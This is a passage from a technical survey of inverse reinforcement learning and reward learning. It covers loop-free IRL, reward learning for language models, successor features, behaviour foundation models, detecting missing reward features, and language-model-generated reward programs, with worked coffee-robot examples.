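All the methods so far alternate between updating a reward or discriminator and improving a policy, which is slow and can be unstable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, published in September 2026, removed this loop for tasks with continuous actions, such as forces on a robot's joints. For a soft-optimal expert, σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Since V does not depend on the action, taking slopes with respect to the action gives

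σ∇_a log π(a|s) = ∇_a Q(s,a)

A diffusion policy can estimate the left side. This is a network that learns to turn random noise into expert-like actions, and in doing so learns in which direction to change an action to make it more likely. The method then has three stages:

1. Fit a network for Q whose slopes match those of the diffusion policy, and which values expert actions slightly above nearby alternatives. Compute V from Q.
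2. Choose an offset b(s) to add to both Q and V in each state.
3. Train the reward network on Q(s,a) − γV(s′), using the adjusted values.

The offset is necessary because slopes with respect to actions do not determine how good one state is compared with another. In the third stage it adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward, which is the same shaping freedom that affects any soft-optimal expert. The demonstrations do not determine the offset, so Chen and colleagues choose it by favouring small rewards and setting the value of states that end the task to zero.

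Chen and colleagues compared the method with eight others, including AIRL, on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand turning a pen, and a task of pushing a T-shaped block. The average correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the next-best method and 0.66 for AIRL. Training for the kitchen took 1.87 hours, including the diffusion policy, while the fastest alternative took 3.33. Performance fell when they used half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because they had fewer expert actions to anchor Q. These tests used the original environments, where even a wrong offset can leave the best policy unchanged. Under different transitions, a wrong offset could cause the same failure as the button reward.

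### Rewards from examples of good text

The same problem arises in language models, with text in place of movements. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing as a decision process in which only the reward is missing: the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). Developers usually train models to reproduce good examples directly, which is called supervised fine-tuning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) classifies this as behavioural cloning, whose losses can grow with the square of the task's length. A learned reward can also score text the model generates.

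AIRL's theorem does not apply to generating text token by token, even though adding a token has a deterministic outcome. Each text has only one immediate predecessor, the same text without its last token. Two texts are therefore linked only if they differ in just their last token, and no chain of links connects the rest. A learner can move reward from one token to the next without changing which complete texts score best.

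Another problem is that a classifier trained to separate expert reasoning from the model's own tends to learn differences in style, as Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) warn in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They therefore counted the model's reasoning as good if it reached the same answer as the expert's, and added corrupted expert reasoning to the bad examples. These labels add information missing from the demonstrations alone, namely that the answer matters more than the style.

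Training with the reward that Fanconi and colleagues learned beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task. On arithmetic word problems, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 70.1% correctly after fine-tuning, 85.8% after training with a reward learned only at the last token, and 38.4% with a reward learned at every token. They note that rewards for every token are harder to optimise reliably.

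Other recent methods need only reference answers, not the expert's reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to distinguish the expert's answers from the model's, while the model learns to make its answers look like the expert's. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the only reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is a reference answer.

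Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, returned to a short list of features chosen by hand. Their classifier sees eight properties of a response, including its length, its topics, and another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. It combines these with their squares and products. The demonstrations were answers that a stronger model had written for adults or for children. A separate model judged how often each trained version of a 3-billion-parameter model beat the original, ignoring ties:

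| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% | – |

After fine-tuning, maximising the two scores directly made the model worse, while the learned reward improved it. The demonstrations therefore contained useful information about how to weigh the features. However, recognising an expert's text differs from judging quality. In a separate test with a larger model, the classifier scored a random demonstration above a random model response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. When it picked the best of 16 of the model's responses, its choice beat a random alternative only 58% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 responses were often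 too similar.

### What the demonstrations leave open

The gradient of deep maximum-entropy IRL shows why a network can fit its data and still learn the wrong reward. A state affects training only through the difference between the expert's visits and the learner's. If neither visits a state, it contributes nothing to the gradient, and the network extrapolates its reward from other states.

Even in the states the expert visits, many internal features can produce the same rewards. Suppose every demonstration for the coffee robot shows the same black laptop on the left of the desk. The network could learn a feature for laptops, for dark rectangles or for the left side of the desk. All three would fit the demonstrations equally well, and repeating the task on the same desk would not distinguish them. If the laptop were silver and on the right, only the laptop feature would lead the robot to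 keep the coffee away from it.

This problem grows with the flexibility of the network. In simulated tasks, Finn and colleagues used 20 to 32 demonstrations to train reward networks with about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters, whereas Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model had 22 weights. Finn and colleagues added two penalties, one on abrupt changes in the reward along a path and one on demonstrations whose reward did not rise steadily towards the end. Both are assumptions about what a sensible reward looks like. They were not enough to learn a reward directly from camera pixels, an attempt that failed because the problem was, in the researchers' words, "too underdetermined".

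Alternating between updating the reward and the policy creates a further gap in the data. Fu and colleagues observed that the reward can lose the guidance it gave an earlier policy, because later training compares the expert only with the current policy. A new agent trained from scratch then passes through states where the reward is no longer reliable. They reduced this effect by keeping samples from the previous 20 rounds.

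For an almond-pouring task, Finn and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress the camera images into a small set of feature points. The reward network used these points to locate the cup, so it did not also have to learn from the few demonstrations how to process images.

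## Features learned from other tasks before the demonstrations

A few dozen demonstrations are rarely enough for a network to learn both the reward features and their weights. A learner can instead first learn features from other experience in the same environment, such as earlier tasks or free exploration, and then use the demonstrations only to find the weights. With 50 learned features, the demonstrations have to determine 50 weights instead of the thousands of parameters in a reward network.

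### Successor features

These methods build on successor features, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced to carry knowledge from one reward to another in the same environment. The successor features of a policy π are its feature expectations, counted from a particular state and action onward:

ψ(s,a) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

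If the reward is w·φ(s), the weights move outside the average as before, so the value of taking action a and then following π is

Q(s,a) = w·ψ(s,a)

Successor features also satisfy a Bellman equation, which relates each step to the next:

ψ(s,a) = φ(s) + γE[ψ(s′,a′)]

This is the usual equation for action values with the features in place of the reward, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (2016) points out. A learner can therefore train successor features with the standard methods for learning values.

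On the coffee robot's direct route, the features (above laptop, delay) are (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1) at the three steps. With γ = 0.9, working backwards gives:

- Last step: ψ = (0, 1)
- Second step: ψ = (1, 1) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (1, 1.9)
- First step: ψ = (0, 1) + 0.9 × (1, 1.9) = (0.9, 2.71)

The same calculation for the first step of the detour gives (0, 4.10). Now suppose the robot serves someone in a hurry, whose weights are −0.2 for the laptop and −0.8 for delay. The robot can compare the routes with two dot products, without planning again. The direct route is worth −0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 2.71 = −2.35 and the detour is worth −3.28, so the robot should take the direct route.

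However, the dot products only evaluate policies that the robot has already practised, so they can't be used to find a third route that would be better for the new weights. Barreto and colleagues partly overcome this by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of the practised policies. With exact successor features, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best of those policies.

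### Learning features from earlier tasks

Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, applied successor features to IRL. Their method, BASIS, has two stages:

1. An agent practises many tasks with known rewards. It learns features that all the tasks share, separate weights for each task, and successor features.
2. The learner receives demonstrations of a new task with an unknown reward. Starting from the pre-trained features, it looks for weights that make the expert's actions probable, assuming that the probability of an action rises exponentially with w·ψ(s,a). It also adjusts ψ to satisfy the Bellman equation along the demonstrated paths, because the expert's policy differs from the ones the agent practised.

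For fixed successor features, the slope of the log-probability of a demonstrated action is

ψ(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) ψ(s,b)

For the coffee robot, whose weights start at zero, this gives the same first update as maximum-entropy IRL, but without solving the planning problem.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that BASIS inferred rewards accurately from fewer than 100 demonstrations. They compared it with IQ-Learn and IQL, two methods based on learning action values, and with a learner pre-trained with IRL on other tasks. In a simulated fruit-picking task, BASIS predicted the expert's rewards more accurately than the other methods did after 100 demonstrations.

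The method works only if the practice tasks resemble the expert's task. In an appendix, Abdulhai and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution. If no practice task penalised carrying coffee over a laptop, nothing in training would have made the network learn a laptop feature. Features can also fit one practice task too closely. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) concluded that features must be independent of the task's optimal policy to be transferable.

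### Learning features without rewards

Later methods need no practice tasks. They learn from recordings of an agent exploring without reward, and researchers call the resulting systems behaviour foundation models. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) uses one of these, the forward-backward representation, to imitate experts.

It starts from the successor measure M(s,a,s⁺), the discounted number of future visits to state s⁺ after taking action a in state s. If the reward depends only on the state reached, the value of an action is the sum of M(s,a,s⁺)r(s⁺) over all states s⁺. M is far too large to store, so two networks approximate it:

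M(s,a,s⁺) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺)

The backward network B describes the state reached with d numbers, and the forward network F describes the current state and action with another d. ρ(s⁺) is the frequency of s⁺ in the exploration data. Multiplying by the reward and summing gives

Q(s,a) ≈ F(s,a,z)·z, with z = Σ ρ(s⁺) B(s⁺) r(s⁺)

The task vector z, which consists of d numbers, is therefore the only information about a reward that the model needs. Pre-training samples many task vectors at random. For each one, it trains a policy π_z that chooses the action with the highest F·z, and it adjusts F and B until the predicted visits satisfy a Bellman equation. If the approximation were exact, π_z would be optimal for the reward that produced z. F then contains the successor features of π_z, for features that are fixed linear combinations of the outputs of B, and z contains the weights on those features.

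### Reading a task vector from demonstrations

With demonstrations there is no reward to put into the formula for z. One solution is to reward each state in proportion to how much more often the expert visits it than the exploration data do, r = ρ_E/ρ. The factor ρ cancels, leaving

z = average of B(s) over the demonstrated states

If the expert visits three states for which B is (1, 0), (1, 2) and (4, 1), then z = (2, 1). The learner computes B once for each state, averages the results and follows π_z. It doesn't need the expert's actions.

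An average discards the order of the states. Pirotta and colleagues give an example with two states, in which one policy always stays where it is and another always switches. Averaged over both starting states, both policies visit each state equally often. Other versions of the method avoid this problem by searching for the z whose policy matches either the expert's actions or the expert's future features from every demonstrated state.

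Pirotta and colleagues tested these versions on 21 simulated tasks, mostly walking and running, with a single demonstration of each. The score is the learner's total reward as a percentage of the expert's:

| Method | Score | Time to produce a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 30.9% | 3 h 14 min |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for expert data (TD3-IL) | 70.0% | 7 h 3 min |
| Forward-backward, average of B | 68.8% | under 5 s |
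| Forward-backward, z fitted to the expert's actions | 68.2% | 1 min |
| Forward-backward, z fitted to the expert's features | 50.9% | – |
| Forward-backward, following the expert's path a few steps ahead | 76.6% | – |

The times exclude pre-training, which has to happen once per environment. Behavioural cloning more than doubled its score when it was restricted to the pre-trained policies. Each of these policies is approximately optimal for some reward, so the restriction rules out most ways of misreading a single demonstration. The highest-scoring method infers no lasting reward. It sets a new goal at every step and cannot continue past the end of the demonstration.

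According to *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024), the forward-backward method had until then worked only on toy problems and relatively simple locomotion. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) then used recordings of human movement to train Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated humanoid and accepts a motion, a goal or a reward as its task. *P-BFM* (2026) adds perception of the terrain. It keeps the task vector independent of the terrain and trains a separate network to adapt each movement to the ground.

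A task vector still depends on the environment where the exploration data was collected, because F predicts visits under that environment's transitions. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) considers changes such as different friction. The method chooses the z with the smallest imitation error under the worst change within a set limit, and the paper reports large improvements over the standard method in three environments. It also shows that if each transition distribution changes by at most ε, the distribution of states the expert visits changes by at most γε/(1−γ). For ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.09 at γ = 0.9 but 0.99 at γ = 0.99, close to the largest possible change of 1. A vector chosen to guard against the worst change may also be a worse estimate of what the expert wanted.

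### Why the most visited states may not be the goal

Rewarding states according to how often an expert visits them can give the wrong reward even if the features are perfect. Suppose a robot has to cross a muddy cell to reach its goal. Each attempt to leave the mud has a one-in-four chance of success, so crossing takes four steps on average, and the demonstration ends after one step at the goal. If the exploration data cover all cells equally, the inferred reward is four times as high for the mud as for the goal, so the best policy for that reward is to stay in the mud.

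Maximum-entropy IRL handles this case better because it divides exp(R(τ)) by Z, the sum of the same quantity over all possible paths. A reward for mud raises the demonstration's score, but it raises Z much more, because a robot that stayed in the mud would score even higher. Averaging B does not correct for this. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) proves that the forward-backward method can consequently fail even after learning an optimal policy for every reward. In the paper's counterexample, the method receives a demonstration of one policy and reproduces a different one.

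Their own method assumes that the expert is trying to reach a particular state. During pre-training, the agent sets itself goals in places it has rarely visited and learns to reach them. A second network learns to predict the goal from each attempt. Because it trains on attempts at both easy and difficult goals, it learns that time spent in the mud is weak evidence of where the robot is going.

This method imitated experts better than the forward-backward method on simulated reaching, pushing and walking tasks, only partly because of better inference. When Wantlin and colleagues gave both methods just the last state of the demonstration, the forward-backward method still did far worse, so it had also learned less during pre-training. The new method also worked for experts rewarded for running, jumping or flipping, once the goals included speeds as well as positions. But it replaces one restriction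 on the reward with another, that the reward must amount to reaching a goal, and Wantlin and colleagues acknowledge that not all rewards do.

### When the reward lies outside the features

If the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the pre-learned features, suitable weights exist and the learner only has to find them. Otherwise, the loss depends on the part it cannot represent, as with teaching risk. Given the true reward at every state, the usual procedure returns the closest weighted sum, as measured by the average squared error over the exploration data:

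ẑ = argmin_z E[(φ(s)·z − r(s))²]

The forward-backward formula for z gives the same closest fit.

Suppose the coffee robot's only relevant feature is whether it is over the left half of the desk. The true reward is −1 above the laptop and 0 elsewhere, and a fifth of the exploration data from the left half comes from above the laptop. The best fit is −0.2 for the entire left half, so the robot treats the laptop like the bare desk beside it. If the exploring agent had rarely passed over the laptop, so that only a fiftieth of the data came from there, the best fit would be −0.02. The average squared error would be smaller, but the robot would have almost no reason to avoid the laptop.

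In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) bound the resulting loss by the largest error in the fitted reward at any state, multiplied by how much the learner's discounted state visits differ from those of the best policy. Least squares reduces the average error rather than the largest, so it can leave a large error at the few states that matter most.

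They propose to start from the least-squares weights and adjust them so that high-reward states score above the rest, while keeping the fitted rewards close to the original fit. They tested this on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, using five kinds of pre-learned features:

| Features | Success with least squares | Success with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% |
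| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% |

Both methods received reward labels, so the failures cannot come from ambiguous demonstrations.

In one maze, raising the number of HILP features from 50 to 500, with the same number of labelled states, cut the success rate of least squares from 74.3% to 9.2%. Adjusting the weights of the 500 features raised it to 79.6%, so the larger set must have been able to represent a good policy that least squares failed to find. A low score is therefore not enough to show that a feature is missing.

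If nobody can label enough states in advance, the agent can collect rewards while acting. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tracks which rewards remain plausible and chooses task vectors that might do well under them. The agent identified and optimised new rewards within a handful of episodes. However, it still searches among weightings of the features it already has, and someone would have to supply the rewards for a human expert's goals.

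### Why features that predict movement can omit what people value

Forward-backward training chooses features that predict where the agent will go, and what matters for this may not matter to a person. The mathematics is simplest for one policy that moves at random and is equally likely to make any move or its reverse. Its successor measure is then a sum of patterns over the states. If a fraction λ of a pattern remains after one step on average, the pattern contributes

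λ + γλ² + γ²λ³ + … = λ / (1 − γλ)

For the coffee robot, whether the cup is on the left or right side of the desk is a slow pattern, because a cup on the left is usually still there one step later. Whether the cup is directly above the laptop or just beside it changes much faster. With γ = 0.99, a pattern with λ = 0.99 contributes about 50, and one with λ = 0.5 contributes about 1. A model with only a few features minimizes squared error by keeping the slow pattern and dropping the fast one, even though the fast one determines whether a spill ruins the laptop. Training on many policies complicates the calculation but still selects features by how well they predict visits.

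Pirotta and colleagues note that imperfections in the pre-trained model can prevent the learner from reaching the best performance, even with infinitely many demonstrations. They suggest a larger model, better exploration data or further training on the new task. A larger model could keep faster patterns, but it could not learn from its training data which of them a person cares about.

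## Detecting a missing feature and asking a person to teach it

The most direct way for a robot to learn which features a person cares about is to ask. To know when to ask, it first has to detect that its features cannot explain what the person did.

### Confidence in the feature list

An ordinary learner looks for the weights that best explain a demonstration. Some weights always come out best, even if every possible choice explains the demonstration badly. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, therefore infer a second quantity together with the weights, a confidence β. In their model, the probability that a person chooses a path τ is

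P(τ | w, β) = exp(−β w·Φ(τ)) / Σ exp(−β w·Φ(τ′))

Here Φ(τ) contains each feature's total along the path τ, w contains the penalties on the features, and the sum runs over all possible paths τ′. β corresponds to 1/σ in a soft-optimal expert, so the person's choices are random at β = 0 and become more consistent as β rises.

Most learners fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues start from a belief b(w, β) over all combinations and update it after each demonstration:

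b′(w, β) ∝ P(τ | w, β) b(w, β)

They scale every weight vector w to length 1 so that β is comparable between them. If the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every w, no weight vector explains the person's behaviour well, which suggests that a feature is missing.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee to a table, and a person guides it away from their body to protect their clothes. The robot tracks only its effort, its height above the table and its closeness to a laptop. To keep the arithmetic small, let there be four possible paths:

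| Path | Effort | Height above table | Closeness to laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Low over the table | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Around the laptop | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Away from the person's body | 3 | 2 | 2 |

At β = 0, each path is 25% likely. At β = 1, the probability of the path away from the body falls to 7% if only effort matters, 17% if only height matters and 10% if only the laptop matters. The path is worse than average on all three features, so any mixture of penalties also makes it less likely as β rises, and the best β is 0 for every weighting. If the person had gone around the laptop instead, a penalty on closeness to the laptop would make that path 71% likely at β = 1 and almost certain at higher values.

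Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a seven-joint arm holding a cup from a cupboard shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 weightings of the same three features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and used 1,500 sampled paths in place of all possible ones. When people had to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they had to keep the cup away from their body, the robot's belief was spread almost evenly over all the weightings and fell on the lowest values of β.

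### What else can raise or lower confidence

The test gave a different result when people demonstrated avoiding their body from another starting position. Some of their paths also happened to keep clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop. Other people took the shortest way around their body and ignored the laptop, which left the robot with low confidence. When all 12 demonstrations were combined, the robot was less confident in the laptop explanation but still slightly favoured it.

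Low confidence can also come from a clumsy demonstration. In another task, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the best path dropped straight to the table and stayed just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which counted as poor behaviour under every weighting. A single demonstration left the robot unsure, but the 12 together identified the table feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that β cannot be used to tell whether a feature is missing or the model of how people choose is wrong.

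Their robot could detect a missing feature more easily than a general learner can, because its weights could only be penalties. The coffee robot that registers only delay could explain the expert's detour by a reward for slowness. If it could only penalise delay, the detour would be the worse of the two routes and β would fall to zero. Allowing more kinds of reward makes a missing feature harder to detect, because some wrong reward is more likely to fit the demonstrations. Only more, and more varied, demonstrations can then reveal that a feature is missing.

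### Ignoring a correction or learning from it

People often correct a robot with a push while it is moving, which leaves no time to consider every weighting. Bobu and colleagues instead compare the push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is its height above the table, and someone twists the cup upright. The twist may also lower the arm slightly, but pressing straight down would have done that with much less effort. So β̂ is low, and the robot mostly ignores the push instead of changing the weight it gives to height.

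In a study with 12 other participants, this reduced the robot's errors when people corrected a feature the robot did not have, but made no significant difference when it had the feature. The robot still did not learn to keep the cup upright, because it had no way to represent that goal.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, used the same signal to start a lesson. Their method, FERL, works as follows:

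1. The person pushes the arm, and the robot estimates β̂.
2. If β̂ is below ε, the robot asks for several feature traces. In each one, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak.
3. A neural network learns the feature from the traces, and the robot adds it to its list with a weight of zero.
4. The robot returns to the original push, updates its weights to account for it and plans a new path.

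To teach a laptop feature, for example, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it sideways until the distance feels safe, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The person can define a new feature this way, while the expert in Haug and colleagues' work could only choose from a fixed set of teachable features.

### Training on a feature trace

The person does not have to put a number on the feature at each position. The network φ only has to give earlier states in a trace higher values than later ones. For an earlier state s and a later state s′, it predicts that s has the higher value with probability

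P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training minimises the sum of −log P(s ≻ s′) over all such pairs. This makes the values fall along each trace, but one trace could still run from 10 to 9 and another from 2 to 1. A second term therefore encourages all starting states to share one value and all final states to share another. If a trace has to start or end partway, the person can add a rough percentage.

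A few traces provide many comparisons. A trace of 31 states contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 4,650, plus 90 pairs of matching starts and ends. The traces also cover states that a good demonstration avoids, since every laptop trace begins above the laptop.

### Experiments with taught features

The 2021 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what this kind of teaching can do. On a seven-joint arm, the researchers taught six features:

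- height above the table
- whether the cup was upright
- horizontal distance from a laptop
- the same distance with the laptop in a new position
- distance from a person, with a wider margin in front than at the sides
- whether the arm passed over or between two objects

The raw state had 27 coordinates for the positions of the joints and objects and nine numbers for the orientation of the hand. When trained on both positions and orientation, the network relied on accidental correlations, so the researchers used only one of the two for each feature. They compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 random positions within the arm's reach. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well, but with ten traces the network learned only the general shape of the two-object feature.

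Bobu and colleagues also compared FERL with deep maximum-entropy IRL in three tasks, each with one feature missing. Both methods received the known features. FERL learned from up to ten traces and a correction, while deep IRL learned from up to ten demonstrations, which were chosen to be informative and contained more states in total. FERL's reward was closer to the true one with every amount of data. It also produced better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions.

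Because of the pandemic, the researchers tested non-experts in a simulator, where people dragged the arm with a mouse. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, gave ten traces for each of three features. Their features were somewhat less accurate than those the researchers taught, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rewards learned from these features still beat deep IRL, even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations from the real arm. However, the researchers supplied the corrections that set the weights.

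In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) removed the initial feature list and taught every feature from scratch. When the researchers taught the features, this method learned better rewards than deep IRL for tasks that depended on two or three features, but it had no reliable advantage with the features the non-experts taught. A single noisy feature had helped alongside an accurate one, but the errors in several noisy features outweighed the benefit.

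In both studies, the researchers told participants which feature to teach, whereas someone who stops a robot in daily life has to work this out alone. Bobu and colleagues think it is fair to assume that people know what they were correcting, but did not test this. They also point out that a person may not know how to demonstrate an abstract feature such as comfort, and that traces are awkward for teaching strict limits, where the feature's value jumps instead of falling gradually.

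### Editing the scene instead of moving the arm

Even someone who knows which feature is missing may be unable to show it by moving the robot's arm. If a cup stands beside the laptop, every movement away from the laptop also takes the arm away from the cup. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026), the person changes the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves the laptop out of the way. Since neither the motion nor the cup has changed, the improvement must come from moving the laptop.

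Ngui and colleagues compared FERL with three networks that also receive the type and properties of each object. With only traces made by moving the arm, all four methods learned to avoid the area around both the laptop and the cup. With scene edits, the network that used hand-designed relations between the hand and each object learned a feature close to the true one. The two graph networks, which had to learn these relations, marked too wide an area. FERL could not connect the feature to the laptop.

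The graph networks did better than FERL when the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. They correctly learned almost no penalty for a closed cup, while FERL gave both cups the same penalty because it had no information about lids. The researchers provided all the traces themselves, so it is unclear how well other people would choose between moving the arm and editing the scene.

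### Asking about features already on the list

A robot may have the right feature and still learn almost nothing about it. When people demonstrate a task, they may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay no attention to the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* models this by giving each feature its own confidence βᵢ:

P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Now wᵢ is a reward weight, and φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the path. If βᵢ is zero, any value of wᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well, so the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

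The method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. It determines what counts as wide by simulating robots that pursue the feature and robots that ignore it. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. If the distance still varies, the person probably doesn't care about it. In simulation, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these questions than with random ones. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than without guidance.

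*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same idea to comparisons, in which a person chooses between two paths. It focuses these comparisons on features that earlier teaching left unclear. Both methods need a list of candidate features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people edit that list in ordinary language. Earlier methods each supported only one kind of edit, such as adding or removing a feature.

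### Learning without a feature list

People may find it easier to judge a robot's behaviour than to identify what is missing from its features. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a network that computes a reward directly from the state, using three kinds of feedback:

- For a demonstration, they generate slightly distorted versions of the path and train the network to score the original higher.
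- For a correction, the network should score the corrected segment above both the robot's original segment and distorted versions of the correction.
- For a preference, it should score the path the person chose above the one they rejected.

Each comparison uses the same formula as feature traces, but with the total reward of a path in place of the feature value of a state. Mehta and Losey train three networks on the same feedback. To ask for a preference, the robot chooses two paths that the networks rank differently, because the answer will show which networks are wrong.

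An experiment with simulated people compared this method with FERL on three tasks. Each method received one demonstration and 19 corrections, and FERL also received ten traces for every missing feature. When the robot had all the relevant features, the new method matched FERL on one task and did worse on the other two. When one or all of the features were missing, it produced better paths than FERL on all three tasks.

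This result doesn't necessarily contradict FERL's advantage over deep IRL, because the experiments measured different things. Mehta and Losey scored the robot's path on the task it had just been taught, while Bobu and colleagues also checked the reward throughout the arm's reach. A reward that works for one task may be wrong elsewhere in that space. The deep IRL baseline also learned only from demonstrations, whereas Mehta and Losey combined all three kinds of feedback and found that this worked better than any one alone.

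In their study with 15 people, each participant gave six inputs per method. The robot's paths were better than those from AIRL and from a method that combined demonstrations with preferences. The study did not include FERL, so it does not show whether ordinary users would do better by teaching features or by correcting behaviour.

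## Using language models to propose and filter features

Teaching a robot a feature takes a person's time, even when the feature is common knowledge. Language models learn common knowledge from text, such as the fact that coffee damages laptops, so researchers use them in place of a feature list. A language model can propose features that would explain the demonstrations, or it can pick out the few recorded components of the state that matter.

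### Explaining the difference between two paths

An early method of the first kind, ALGAE, comes from Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. It repeats three steps:

1. The robot plans the best path under its current reward.
2. A language model receives this path, the person's demonstration, a description of the scene and the list of known features. It names one new feature that would explain the difference and writes code to compute it.
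3. Maximum-entropy IRL fits weights to the extended list.

In one test, a simulated arm carried a coffee cup, and the missing feature was distance to a laptop. Peng and colleagues then moved the laptop and scored the robot's new paths from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). ALGAE scored 0.93. When the language model listed all the features at once from a task description, the score was 0.54, because the list included many irrelevant features. Learning directly from the 97 numbers of the raw state gave 0.38, no better than choosing paths at random.

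The contrast did not always help. When the missing feature was distance to a person, ALGAE scored 0.53, the same as a reward that the language model wrote without seeing a demonstration. ALGAE also used the true features, which a real robot would not have, to decide when the robot's path was close enough to the demonstration to stop adding features.

### Evolving a reward program

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, let a language model write the whole reward function as a Python program. It starts from expert trajectories and "negative" trajectories, which come from an agent acting at random. The language model examines examples and writes a first set of programs, each of which turns a state into a reward. GRACE then scores each program r by its fitness:

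f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s))

D is AIRL's discriminator, with the program's reward in place of the trained function. A program has high fitness if it gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to negative ones.

Suppose the coffee robot's negative states are all above the laptop, its expert states are all elsewhere, and π(a|s) is 0.5 throughout. A program that gives 0 everywhere has a fitness of −1.50. A program that gives −2 above the laptop and 2 elsewhere has a fitness of −0.31. The highest possible fitness is 0.

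GRACE uses an evolutionary search to find better programs. It picks a parent program with probability proportional to exp(f), so it would pick the better of these two 77% of the time. The language model receives the parent's code, a sample of the states the parent scored incorrectly and the rewards it gave them, and rewrites the code to correct the errors. GRACE keeps the fittest programs and repeats the process, for up to 100 generations in these experiments.

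One example comes from BabyAI, a set of simulated grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". An early program gave the full reward when the agent was next to the ball, or when the ball had disappeared from the grid. After many rewrites, the program required the agent to be directly facing the ball to get the full reward.

Trajectories from an agent acting at random seldom come close to succeeding, so GRACE can also train a policy on the best program so far and add that policy's trajectories to the negative examples. The programs then have to distinguish the expert from an agent that exploits their mistakes. Sapora and colleagues did this ten times in their tests on simulated walking robots, but not in their other tests.

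GRACE uses AIRL's discriminator but not its separate shaping function, so Fu and colleagues' proof that AIRL recovers the true reward does not apply to GRACE. If a reward program separates expert states from other states well but an agent learns slowly from it, GRACE asks the language model to make the reward rise steadily along the expert's trajectories. This greatly sped up learning in a task with two doors. But the language model can add terms other than potential shaping, and those terms can change which policy is best.

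### Results on robots, grids and phones

For the walking robots, Sapora and colleagues trained new policies on the finished programs and measured their average total reward over five runs:

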